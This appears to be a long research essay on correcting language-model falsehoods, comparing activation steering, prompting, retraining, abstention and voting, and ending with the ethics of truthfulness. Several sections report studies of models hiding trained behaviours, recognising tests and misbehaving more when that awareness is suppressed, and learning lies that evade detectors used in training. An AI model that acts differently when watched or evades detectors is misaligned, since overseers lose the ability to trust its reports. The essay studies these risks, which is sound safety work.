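The complaint that the weights still produce the false answer suggests an easy remedy, which is to put the correction in the weights. For a constant shift, this takes one line of algebra. In the ITI formula, zᵢ is a head's output, Qᵢ is its matrix and α·σᵢ·θᵢ is the shift. Because matrix multiplication distributes over addition,

Σᵢ Qᵢ(zᵢ + α·σᵢ·θᵢ) = Σᵢ Qᵢzᵢ + α·Σᵢ Qᵢ(σᵢ·θᵢ)

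The first sum on the right is what the layer computes without steering. The second doesn't contain z, so it is the same list of numbers for every token of every question. Neural networks already have a place for such a constant, called a bias, which a layer adds whatever its input. Li and colleagues point out that a developer can calculate the second sum once and store it as the layer's bias:

b = α·Σᵢ Qᵢ(σᵢ·θᵢ)

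For example, suppose a head outputs 3, Q multiplies it by 2, and steering adds 0.5 to the head's output. The result is 2 × 3.5 = 7. Adding a bias of 1 after Q instead gives the same result, 6 + 1 = 7. If the head outputs 10, both methods give 21. Once the bias is added, the developer can delete the steering code. Li and colleagues released a version of LLaMA-2-7B edited this way, so anyone who downloads it gets the correction along with the weights.

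Steering is exactly equivalent to a bias only if it is also applied to the prompt, because a bias acts on every token the model processes. That difference could matter a great deal, since Llama's honesty depended heavily on steering the prompt.

A correction that switches on and off can't become a bias, because its size varies from token to token, but a developer could still build the mirror method into the network as a single extra neuron. The method adds 2α·max(0, m − h·v) times v, and a standard type of artificial neuron also takes the larger of zero and a weighted sum. The extra neuron would have −v as its input weights, m as its bias and 2αv as its output weights.

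The difference between a temporary and a permanent change is smaller than it looks. A developer could move a steering vector into the weights without changing a single answer, so the objection can't depend on where the numbers are stored. If the vector was covering a fault before the move, it still covers it afterwards. The move makes things slightly worse, because nobody can then switch the correction off for comparison by setting α to zero.

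Subtracting a constant is sometimes the right repair. The small Qwen model that always answered YES had an unwanted constant in its margin, which subtraction can remove. But the best threshold depended on how the question was phrased, so the repair worked only for certain phrasings. By contrast, the damaged Llama model gave misaligned answers on many subjects, and a shift toward honesty removed only some of them.

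### Does the search for the cause stop?

None of these experiments measured what developers do after they install a correction. The claim that they stop looking is a prediction, but a believable one, because developers have deadlines and can easily forget a problem when no recurring expense reminds them of it. Steering adds almost no running time. Llama-3.3-70B took 60.88 milliseconds per token without steering and between 60.62 and 61.29 with it, a difference Herbster and colleagues attribute to noise.

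But a developer can use a correction while still looking for the cause. If the best steering method in the triage study also caught hazards the model missed in new patients, without too many false alarms, it would be hard to justify withholding it for months while engineers worked out why the model missed them.

Logging corrections can also help developers find the fault. Each time the target or mirror method moves a token, the developer can record the question, the token's position in the text and the size of the shift. If most large shifts occur on questions about drug interactions, the developer knows where to look. Without the correction, the developer might have learned of these faults only through complaints. A constant shift can't help in this way, because it moves every token by the same amount.

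The log's usefulness depends on the detector. Suppose a model is wrong a tenth of the time, and the detector is the one imagined earlier, which flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. In 1,000 answers, it would flag 80 errors, miss 20, and wrongly flag 90 right answers. A team could use that log by starting with the largest shifts. A log based on Llama's honesty boundary would be much less useful, because ordinary exam questions often fell on the wrong side and would have filled it with false reports.

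Even a good log helps only if somebody reads it. A company that counts corrections as successes may see a rising number of them as proof that the system works, when the rise could mean that the model is getting worse.

### Does the model learn to get around it?

Correcting a model only after training avoids rewarding it for evading the correction. Training rewards whatever satisfies the measure in use, and Li and colleagues note that when the measure is the approval of a human or AI annotator, some form of deception could be the best strategy. Training a model to satisfy a probe carries a similar risk, since the weights might change to suit the probe without the answers improving. A vector used only in deployment doesn't carry this risk, because the weights don't change in response to it.

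This protection lasts only while the developer keeps the correction out of training. If the vector stays on during a later round, the steered answers will already be right, so training will have little error to reduce and the model may never learn to produce those answers without the vector. Even without training on the vector, a team can accidentally select for hidden faults. If it builds ten versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on tests with steering on, it will tend to pick a version whose faults the vector hides well.

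An internal correction can also fail to hold in a model that was never trained against it. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, occasionally recovered from steering partway through a reply.

### Using steering to find faults

Steering can also expose a fault instead of correcting it. AuditBench, a set of tests for people who inspect models, uses models fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An AI agent acts as the investigator and tries to identify the behaviour. When Herbster and colleagues let it steer the model with their honesty vector, the investigator uncovered the behaviour in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. With the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool, the investigator succeeded in only 35% to 39% of cases, no better than without steering.

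Used this way, the vector shows the investigator what is wrong with the weights instead of covering it up, so the developer can go on to fix it. The vector also doesn't have to be as reliable, because an audit that raises a false alarm 10% of the time only requires some extra checking, whereas a correction that breaks 10% of good answers does harm every day.

The researchers computed this direction from scenarios in which the model had always made a mistake, so an honest answer was always an admission. The direction may therefore have captured a tendency to admit fault as well as a tendency to tell the truth. The improvement on MASK's factual questions is evidence that it captured more than willingness to admit fault. But an auditor would want to test it on models that have done nothing wrong, to see how often they confess anyway.

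### Models that recognise a test

One conversation in the honesty study concerns Volkswagen's defeat device, software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. A language model that behaves well because it recognises a test would have a similar fault, and ordinary tests would miss it.

Models seem to hold information internally about whether they are being tested. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that simple probes on Llama-3.3-70B can distinguish test prompts from real ones, and that they correctly classify current safety tests as tests. This information may not appear in the model's replies. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open models almost never mentioned being tested when placed in scenarios designed to tempt them into misconduct.

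Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a search for such unspoken awareness with a tool that turns activations into short descriptions in words. In one scenario, the model was a cooking assistant instructed to slip sponsored products into its advice without telling the user. Its replies never mentioned a test, but the tool's descriptions included "Evaluating an assistant's authenticity". Across Anthropic's automated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of a test, in the text, the activations or both, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In 465 real coding sessions, the tool found unspoken awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns.

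To find out whether the awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed it in an early version of the model. The researchers computed directions in the model's internal state for recognising a test, being monitored and behaving differently when observed, then steered away from each in turn. They set the steering strength to a tenth of the state's typical length, about the most they could use without making the model produce odd text. As controls, they used directions from unrelated sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

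The model mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved moderately more. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. Deception toward users rose slightly, with no conversation scoring above 4 out of 10. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The unrelated directions had little effect. When Anthropic later ran the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7 with the same three directions, deception rose by more than it had in earlier models.

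It isn't obvious what these increases mean. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes two explanations that Anthropic offered for a similar result in that model. The first is that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, because real users don't look like testers. The second is that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse. It would then do the same with real users, and the tests would be a fair guide to its behavior. thezvi remarks that it should not be very hard to find out which is right.

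Another possible explanation is that the direction for "this is a test" overlaps substantially with one for "something is wrong with this request", so suppressing the first also weakens the second. The model would then help with more harmful requests because steering had made it less cautious, whatever role its awareness of tests had played. The train sentences can't rule this out because they have nothing to do with suspicion. A better control would be a direction for suspicion unrelated to testing.

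Steering also puts a model into states that no prompt can produce exactly, so bad conduct that appears only under steering may never occur in use. Such conduct justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that the fault exists. Developers can check some of this without changing the activations. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing system prompt instructions for a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated evaluation awareness, even in capable models. If misconduct rises after that change too, steering is unlikely to be the cause. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes steering open reasoning models both toward and away from test awareness, which gives another check. If awareness drives good conduct, conduct should improve with more of it and worsen with less.

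The question has become more pressing since April. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post from November, cheema (2026) reviews the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released that month. In 43% of the audit conversations, a reviewer with access to the model's internals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Among slightly older models, the figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. (The 7.6% for Mythos Preview counts single turns, so it isn't comparable.) cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

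A steering vector that seems to make a model honest may have been tested only in scenarios that the model recognised as tests. Developers could check whether the improvement depends on that recognition by steering toward honesty and away from test awareness at the same time, provided the two directions don't interfere with each other.

### What counts as a repair

As a working definition, a developer has repaired a fault if the model still gives the right answer on new kinds of question, after later training, and after the developer removes the correction. A useful definition has to depend on what the model does, not on whether the change is in the weights, because folding a vector into the weights gives the same answers as applying it while the model runs.

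To test whether a correction removed the fault, a developer can simply run the weights without the vector, as a customer with different software might, and count how many right answers remain. All the honesty results for Llama fail this test. A folded vector passes because it is part of the weights, so passing alone doesn't show that the fault is gone.

The developer should test a correction on questions that differ in more than names and dates from those used to compute it. A direction computed from confessions of workplace mistakes, for example, should be tested on factual questions, games and long conversations, as Herbster and colleagues did. The developer should also measure faults that the correction did not target but that may share the same cause. In the damaged Llama model, the correction restored honesty completely but reduced the other misaligned answers by only 41% to 49%, which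 is good evidence that the cause was still there.

For the last test, the developer trains the model on something unrelated, leaves the correction off and asks the questions again. Many changes that developers make through ordinary training would also fail this test. Llama's original safety training was in its weights, and the model gave no misaligned answers until the researchers fine-tuned it on risky financial material. Afterwards, 40.7% of its answers were misaligned. Training on harmful material is a severe test, so a developer might reasonably begin with something milder, such as examples of customer service.

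Results will usually be a matter of degree, so it makes sense to report the share of right answers that remain right in each test. In the case of the wrong launch date for the Model S, a developer could claim a repair if the model, with no vector applied, pointed out the error in the literature review, caught a similar error while filling in a spreadsheet, and still did both after its next round of training.

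## Would prompting, retraining or abstaining work better?

Instead of steering with a correctness signal, a developer could write a better prompt, retrain the model, or leave the model unchanged and withhold answers that look doubtful. Researchers have tested all three, sometimes on the same questions they used to test steering.

### Prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, fine-tuning and a range of internal methods on two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The models had to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. Steering used a direction for each concept, usually computed from 144 examples. For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept.

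A judge model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A zero on any scale made the overall score zero, so a method got no credit for an answer if forcing the concept in made the text incoherent.

Prompting was the best way to introduce a concept, and fine-tuning came second. Only one internal method, which learned its direction and strength together, came close to them. Internal methods, which read the model's activations, did best at the separate task of detecting whether a text contained the concept.

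Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark underestimated one kind of steering, which amplifies one of the thousands of features that a separate network finds in the activations. They chose features by checking which ones were active on forum posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and set the strength for each feature separately. Steering then performed almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, but still worse than prompting. They also suggest that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That may make the comparison an unfair test of steering, but a developer choosing between the two still has good reason to use the advantage.

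A bigger problem is that an instruction to be accurate doesn't contain the right answer, whereas an instruction to mention the Golden Gate Bridge contains everything the model needs to comply. We should therefore expect prompts to help less with correctness than they did with the tasks in AxBench, and the results are mixed. Example answers in the prompt beat ITI on TruthfulQA, but on Chen and colleagues' false premises, steering did much better than an instruction to check the user's facts.

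On medical exam questions, prompts worked no better than steering. Liu tried ten prompt variants on Llama-3.1-8B, and the best raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Asking the model to criticise and revise its answer lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 63.0%, because the model corrected 133 wrong answers but changed 208 correct ones to wrong ones. A prompt can't identify which answers are wrong, so the model may change correct ones too.

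### Training a model to be honest

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, tested its methods on 32 models that showed different forms of dishonesty. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of safety research, these models were honest 27% of the time on average. Fine-tuning them to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged deception raised this to 52%, although the training examples were unrelated to the test settings. Adding prompts that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%.

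Steering toward honesty and probes for truth both did worse than prompting and fine-tuning. The best way to detect a lie was to ask a model whether its own statement was truthful, which gave an AUROC of 0.82, while asking an honesty-trained model gave 0.88. These results favor fine-tuning over steering, but even the best combination left more than a third of answers dishonest.

Herbster and colleagues' later results with Llama-3.3-70B are more favorable to steering. The two studies used different models and tests, so we can't tell which method would do better on the same model and tests. Larger models may also respond better to steering toward honesty, or the later study may have found a better direction.

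Developers can also train a model directly to resist pressure from users. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes a method from Google that trains a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a misleading cue. On MMLU questions, the share of answers that resisted the cue rose from about 73% to 90%, with no loss of accuracy. Another method, from researchers in Copenhagen and at Anthropic, fine-tunes one copy of a model toward a behaviour and another away from it, then uses the difference between their weights to adjust the model. This raised the share of right answers under misleading cues from 66% to 76%. Steering activations harmed performance when it had a similar effect.

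But retraining has side effects too. Google used its method to make Gemini 2.5 Flash resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The jailbreaks' success rate fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered in one test also fell, from 95% to about 75%. A developer would have to check a retrained model for such losses as carefully as a steered one.

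### Training on the signal

Honesty training relies on examples of honest answers and doesn't use the correctness signal. A developer can also turn the signal into a reward. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, used such a reward to train Google's Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false claims.

The researchers first had the model write long answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, picked out the claims and marked each one as supported or not. They used these labels to fit two probes. One finds the words that make up a claim, and the other estimates from the activations whether the claim is false.

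Suppose the model writes that a chemist was born in Lyon, and the probe rates this as probably false. In a separate context, the model then has to choose whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and write a suitable reply. Two further probes grade the reply, one for retractions and one for corrections. The researchers multiplied this grade by scores for clear writing and for staying on topic, so an off-topic correction earned little reward. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, so they also adjusted the reward to keep corrections at about 60% of the total.

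Reinforcement learning, which makes well-rewarded replies more likely, then changed the model's weights over 360 steps. The probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model while it processed the same text as the model being trained. Changes to the trained model's own activations had no effect on the frozen copy, so the model could raise its reward only by writing different words.

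When the researchers used the probes while the trained model answered, and chose the best of 32 replies for each flagged claim, false claims fell by 58%. This figure has three parts, and the retrained weights by themselves account for the smallest:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims, without any probes | 10 |
| Corrections inserted into the text make later claims more accurate | 35 |
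| Corrections and retractions resolve false claims directly | 13 |

Even the 35 points come only partly from the training. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's own summary, reports that inserting corrections from the original, untrained model gave 24.9 points. If a developer removes the probes and runs the new weights alone, as in the test for a repair, the model makes about a tenth fewer false claims than the original. Most of the 58% comes from a correction that has to stay switched on, though it works through visible text instead of hidden shifts.

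The detector also limits how much the method can do. It caught 56% of the false claims, and 85% of the claims it flagged were false. The model fixed 22% of the false claims the detector caught, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%. So out of 100 false claims, the detector missed 44, and the model fixed about 12, retracted about 20 and mishandled the other 24. The detector would also have flagged about 10 true claims.

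The side effects were small compared with those of most steering. MMLU accuracy fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and results on nine other benchmarks changed by no more than about a point. The model made as many claims as before, so it hadn't avoided errors by saying less. But Gemini produced both the training labels and the final grades, so any mistakes it makes consistently would not show up in the results.

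The probes still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among replies, the rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same whether the probes read the activations of the frozen copy or those of the trained model. In a separate test with 256 replies from the original model, choosing by probe gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than asking the model to rate its own replies. Prasad and colleagues accept that longer training might eventually teach the model to fool the probes.

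### Honesty or evasion

That danger arises because a model can score well with a detector either by telling the truth or by lying in a way the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave, of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, studied when each happens in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). They used 65,000 simulated conversations, each with a list of facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one.

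The researchers fitted a lie detector to 5% of the data and used it to flag suspected lies for simulated human raters. The raters preferred an unflagged lie to the truth 73% of the time, but preferred the truth to a flagged lie 88% of the time. They then trained Llama 3 models to produce the answers the raters preferred.

If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a lie chosen at random beats the truth with probability

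0.73(1 − t) + 0.12t

This falls below one half once *t* passes about 38%. At *t* = 0.65, a random lie beats the truth only a third of the time. Yet *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), FAR.AI's account of the experiments, reports that models trained in one way still lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector caught 60% to 70% of lies. They had learned to tell the kind of lie the detector doesn't flag, which beat the truth 73% of the time.

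The conditions for honesty were fairly clear:

- **Detector sensitivity.** When the detector caught more than 80% of lies, the trained models lied less than 25% of the time. The training data then contained few examples of a successful lie to learn from.
- **Training method.** The worst results came from GRPO, in which the model writes its own answers during training and can stumble on lies that work. With DPO, which uses a fixed set of answer pairs, models lied about half as often on average and never in more than 65% of answers.
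- **Closeness to the original model.** Developers can penalise a model for drifting away from its starting point, which here was honest. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a stronger penalty cut GRPO's rate of lying from as much as 95% to as little as 25%.

FAR.AI recommends training with a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, a method like DPO, and a substantial penalty for drift from the original model. When models still lied after training, the detector used in training almost always missed the lies. So even if training reduces lying, the developer may not be able to detect the lies that remain.

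Goodfire's probes kept working even though its model learned by writing its own replies, the riskier method in these experiments. Using a frozen copy can't fully explain this, because Cundy and Gleave's detector also affected training only through the labels on the answers. The incentives probably matter more, since Cundy and Gleave's raters rewarded undetected lies, whereas nothing in Goodfire's reward favoured a false correction over a true one. A developer who adds a probe to training that also rewards pleasing the user would be closer to Cundy and Gleave's situation.

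### Lies the detector hasn't seen

Developers can measure a detector's sensitivity only on lies they already have, and it may be much lower on new ones. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026). The lies included contradicting a known fact under pressure, pretending to lack an ability and giving a false account of how the model reached its answer. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to classify answers as lies or not, training on half of the lie types and testing on the other half.

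The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 for the types used in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 for new types. If the scores for lies and truths follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 10% of truthful answers catches about 85% of lies at an AUROC of 0.95, but only 30% to 37% at 0.70 to 0.75. A detector that looks sensitive enough to use in training could therefore have a sensitivity on new types in the range where FAR.AI's models learned to lie.

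How well the detectors transferred seemed to depend on surface resemblance between cases. Training them on cases where a model denied that it could draw pictures in text helped them detect a model pretending to be bad at chess, since in both cases the model claimed to lack an ability. Training on factual lies did not help them detect lies told while playing a role. These detectors answered questions in words instead of reading activations directly, so a probe might do better. But Orgad and colleagues' correctness probes also transferred poorly between tasks.

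Developers could instead ask a bigger model to detect lies. Qwen3-235B did so with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning, but some scenarios instructed the model being tested to lie, which made the lie obvious to anyone reading the whole transcript.

In some cases there may have been no lie to detect. Hopkins and colleagues showed a model multiple-choice examples in which the right option had a star beside it, then put the star beside a wrong option in a new question. The model chose the starred option and gave a plausible explanation that didn't mention the star. If the part of the computation that produces the explanation has no information about why the model chose that option, the model isn't hiding the reason, and training can't teach the model to report it.

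Models that researchers train to lie raise a similar doubt. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute examined seven families of such models and, for most families, found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. Results from these models are therefore hard to interpret. The same may be true of some of the models in Anthropic's study.

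### Leaving the answer alone

A developer can avoid many of these problems by using the signal only to decide whether to withhold an answer, attach a warning, try again or send the question to a person.

Liu, whose steering failed on medical questions, used a probe in this way on the same 1,273 test questions. The probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.610, which is weak but better than the 0.569 achieved by the best of five standard uncertainty measures. The probe's AUROC had reached 0.716 during development. Liu attributes most of the drop to a change in how randomly the model chose its words, so changing even a routine setting can weaken a probe.

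When the model answered only the 60% of questions that the probe rated highest, its accuracy was 72.3%, which is 5.5 percentage points higher than when it answered every question. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would normally get about 668 right and 332 wrong. If it abstains on 400 of them, it gets 434 right and 166 wrong. Abstaining therefore avoids 166 wrong answers but loses 234 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

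Answering 70% of the questions was a better choice. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points, and the model avoided about 140 wrong answers while losing about 160 right ones. In medicine, a wrong answer could easily be several times as bad as no answer, so even this weak probe might be useful there, though it would not be for a trivia game.

Sending the withheld questions to a person avoids some of this loss. If a physician gets 90% of those 300 questions right, the model and the physician together answer about 777 of the 1,000 correctly, compared with 668 for the model alone. But referring 300 questions at random would give about 738, so most of the improvement comes from the physician, and the probe adds only about 40 right answers.

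A warning is less drastic than abstaining, since readers still get every answer. However, more than half of the warnings at this setting would appear on correct answers, and readers may learn to ignore them.

Developers can also ask the model for its confidence. When Liu asked for a percentage, the AUROC was 0.635, slightly better than the probe's. But asking lowered the model's accuracy by 5.7 points, whereas a probe doesn't change the answer.

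### Trying again

Resampling gave the largest gain on these questions. Liu had the model answer each question ten times and took the most common answer, which raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points to 72.7%.

Majority voting works if the model is usually right. Say only two answers are in play and the model gives the right one 70% of the time. Then the majority of three attempts is right with probability

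0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If the model gives the right answer only 30% of the time, the same calculation shows that voting gives it only 21.6% of the time, so voting makes accuracy worse. Voting corrected all of Liu's overthinking errors on the training questions, but only because Liu had defined them as errors on questions the model usually gets right. It corrected only 18.6% of the other errors.

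Generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one. A probe can reduce this by choosing from fewer answers. With three answers, choosing by probe gave 70.6% accuracy and voting gave 69.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. With ten, voting gave 72.7% and the probe 70.7%. At least one of the ten answers was right for 94.2% of questions, so both methods often fail to pick a right answer when the model has produced one.

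Agreement among the ten answers predicts correctness well, with an AUROC of 0.804, and measuring it doesn't require access to activations. It fails when the model repeats the same error. For example, a model that has learned to associate Barack Obama with Chicago could give Chicago as his birthplace all ten times.

### Cost, reversibility and the signal

These options cost money at different points. Steering adds almost nothing to the running time, while a longer prompt adds some computation to every request and voting multiplies the cost of every answer. Retraining is expensive at the start, but afterwards the only added expense is the tests it requires. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps of training, and estimated that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,064. The main expense of abstention is paying people to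 handle the withheld questions.

Prompts are as easy to undo as steering. Fine-tuning is harder to undo, because restoring the earlier weights also discards any useful training done since. Voting and abstaining don't change the model, so there is nothing to undo.

Steering has a disadvantage here that is easy to miss, because it alters the numbers the probe reads. If the probe's score is w·h and steering adds α·d to the state, the new score is

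w·(h + α·d) = w·h + α(w·d)

Suppose a probe has weights w and steering adds αd to the state it reads. With w·d = 0.5 and α = 4, every answer's score rises by 2, whether or not the answer has become right. A monitor that keeps its old threshold would approve many wrong answers. Adding a fixed vector preserves the order of the scores, so the developer can correct for the shift by moving the threshold. The target method that Herbster and colleagues used moves every low-scoring state to the same point along the probe's direction, so those states all get the same score and no threshold can separate them. A developer who wants to steer and monitor at once should therefore put the probe at a layer before the steered one.

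Other options affect the signal less directly. A new prompt shifts the activations, so the developer may have to reset the threshold, as Villuri and colleagues found when they reworded their logic questions. Retraining could make a probe useless, especially if the probe was part of the reward, so the developer needs to retest it on fresh labels. Voting and abstaining don't change the signal, and each case a person reviews adds a labelled example for improving the probe.

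### Matching the option to the gap

The best choice depends on why the model's answer differs from what it knows. Steering is not the first choice for any of the gaps in the table below. Simpler methods do as well or better on most of them. The clearest case for steering is work requests that contain false premises, but it still hasn't been tested there on requests with nothing wrong in them.

| Type of gap | How to recognise it | What to try first | What to try next |
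|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | Output scores rank answers about as well as a probe does | Move the threshold or add worked examples to the prompt | Set a threshold for each phrasing |
| Unstable answer | The model is right in most repeated attempts | Take a majority vote | Let a probe choose among a few attempts |
| Pressure from the task or user | The model is right when asked neutrally | Ask it to check the facts | Train it to resist misleading cues, or steer and count needless objections |
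| Learned dishonesty | The model contradicts what it says in other settings | Fine-tune for honesty and add honesty prompts | Steer during audits to find what remains |
| Signal missing from the output | A probe ranks answers well but output scores don't | Let the probe choose among several attempts | Train on the probe's signal using a frozen copy, or steer |
| Strong false association | The model repeats the same error about a well-known subject | Check a reference source or ask a person | Retrain on corrected facts |
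| Missing knowledge | Neither a probe nor the output scores rank answers well | Abstain or ask a person | Supply the missing information in the prompt |

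## When may a model rightly not say what it knows, and who decides what is correct?

Choosing among these options assumes that the developer ought to act in the first place. The moral case for acting has four premises:

1. The developer can tell that an answer is probably false.
2. Users will rely on the answer.
3. The developer can correct it at an acceptable cost.
4. Letting people rely on a probable falsehood that one could correct at an acceptable cost is negligent.

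If all four are true, leaving the answer alone is negligent. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) proposes a similar standard for AI systems in general, under which they should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. What is feasible depends partly on the information the system had. A good correctness signal therefore strengthens the case for negligence, because a developer whose own probe flagged an answer can hardly claim that nobody could have known.

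By this argument, a developer must act but doesn't have to use steering. The standard Evans and colleagues propose almost never requires a system to reveal anything, so a developer could also meet it by having the model admit doubt or decline to answer.

Premise 1 fails when the signal is poor, as it was for Llama's errors about well-known people, and when experts disagree about the answer. Premise 2 fails in fiction, because readers don't take it as fact. Premise 3 fails when a correction makes more answers wrong than it fixes, which rules out steering any model above its break-even accuracy. The argument also doesn't cover refusals, since a model that declines to answer hasn't said anything false.

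### Truthfulness and honesty

An honest system says only what it believes, and a truthful one says only what is true. Evans and colleagues also call a system undeluded if it believes only what is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but a system can be truthful without being honest. Suppose a model believes that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. If it says "Chicago", it is being honest, even though the answer is false. If a developer steers it into saying "Honolulu" without changing that belief, its answer is truthful but no longer honest.

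Someone who wants to know Obama's birthplace is better off with the steered model. Honesty matters more when nobody knows the correct answer, because an honest model's replies at least show what the model has worked out. If a developer has steered the replies toward its own labels, they mostly show what the developer thinks.

Evans and colleagues still prefer to build standards around truthfulness, because inspectors can then check a statement without settling what it means for an AI system to believe something. They compare a complex system to a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false. We might say the company has lied, even though she hasn't. A model with the right answer in its middle layers and a wrong one at its output is similar. With a rule against falsehoods, we can hold the developer responsible without deciding which layer holds the belief.

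A rule that required only honesty would also have a loophole, because a system that believes a falsehood can state it without lying. Evans and colleagues warned in 2021 that developers could exploit this especially easily if they could change a system's beliefs temporarily and on demand. Steering is a crude version of that ability. A company could steer its sales assistant to internally represent a product as safe whenever a customer asked about it. An inspector who compared the assistant's words with its activations might find no lie.

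### Whose truth a probe learns

A probe learns to reproduce the labels on its training examples, so a developer who steers with it moves the model toward what the labellers believe. Suppose the labellers are right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, the model's internal representation is right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two disagree on 14 questions in every 100, and the labellers are right on 9.5 of those. Even if the probe copied the labellers perfectly and steering always worked, the developer would correct those 9.5 answers but replace 4.5 true answers with false ones.

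That is still a net gain, but if the labellers were right only 85% of the time, the same procedure would lower accuracy from 90% to 85%. This could happen on a disputed subject, or if the model knew more than the people labelling its answers. Evans and colleagues compare people judging a very capable AI system to a hunter-gatherer judging the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs.

A developer might reply that the probe finds what the model itself believes, and that the labels only help to locate it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four requirements for counting a representation in a model as a belief. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

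**Accuracy** means that what the probe decodes is mostly true on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Researchers can test this only on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. A probe with a high score may have learned any of these instead of truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a published truth probe's data, such as "Penguins cannot fly" alongside "Penguins can fly". The probe's accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

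**Coherence** means that the decoded beliefs fit together. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model shouldn't believe it is both. However, a decoding method that picks up "most Westerners believe this" instead of the model's own beliefs can also pass such a test.

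**Uniformity** means that the same decoding method works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. Without it, a probe fitted on settled facts can't reveal what the model believes about anything else.

**Use** means the model relies on the representation when it produces text. For example, suppose a user asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If shifting the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false makes it choose the newspaper, that is evidence of use.

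The correctness probes in this research often meet the accuracy requirement but do worse on the others. Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred poorly between tasks, which is evidence against uniformity. The truth probe that Tiwari and colleagues tested relied mostly on features that mattered little to the model's answer, which is only weak evidence of use. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether language models have any representation that meets all four requirements. Until someone finds one, a developer who reports that steering made a model "more honest" has usually shown only that the model agrees with the labels more often.

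Some probes depend less on the developer's opinions than others. Casademunt and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of identical statements, such as the claim that the blue whale is the largest mammal. In each pair, the user had told the model to give accurate information in one case and false information in the other. The probe could flag many false answers about politics, though nobody had to label political claims to train it. The researchers did use labelled answers to choose the instructions that worked best out of ten versions.

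### Fiction, danger and secrets

A novelist who asks a model to write a character who believes the Earth is flat wants false sentences, and correcting them would ruin the dialogue. The case is different if the user starts to rely on the answers. For example, someone role-playing a visit to a doctor might ask about the safe dose of a drug he really takes. A probe that detects only falsehood would not distinguish the flat-Earth dialogue from a wrong dose.

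A model should withhold dangerous information, whatever the user wants. An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, lists helping to create biological or nuclear weapons among the things they should never do (OpenAI, 2025). The risk of giving a fake recipe instead of refusing is that a chemistry student with an innocent question could receive it and rely on it.

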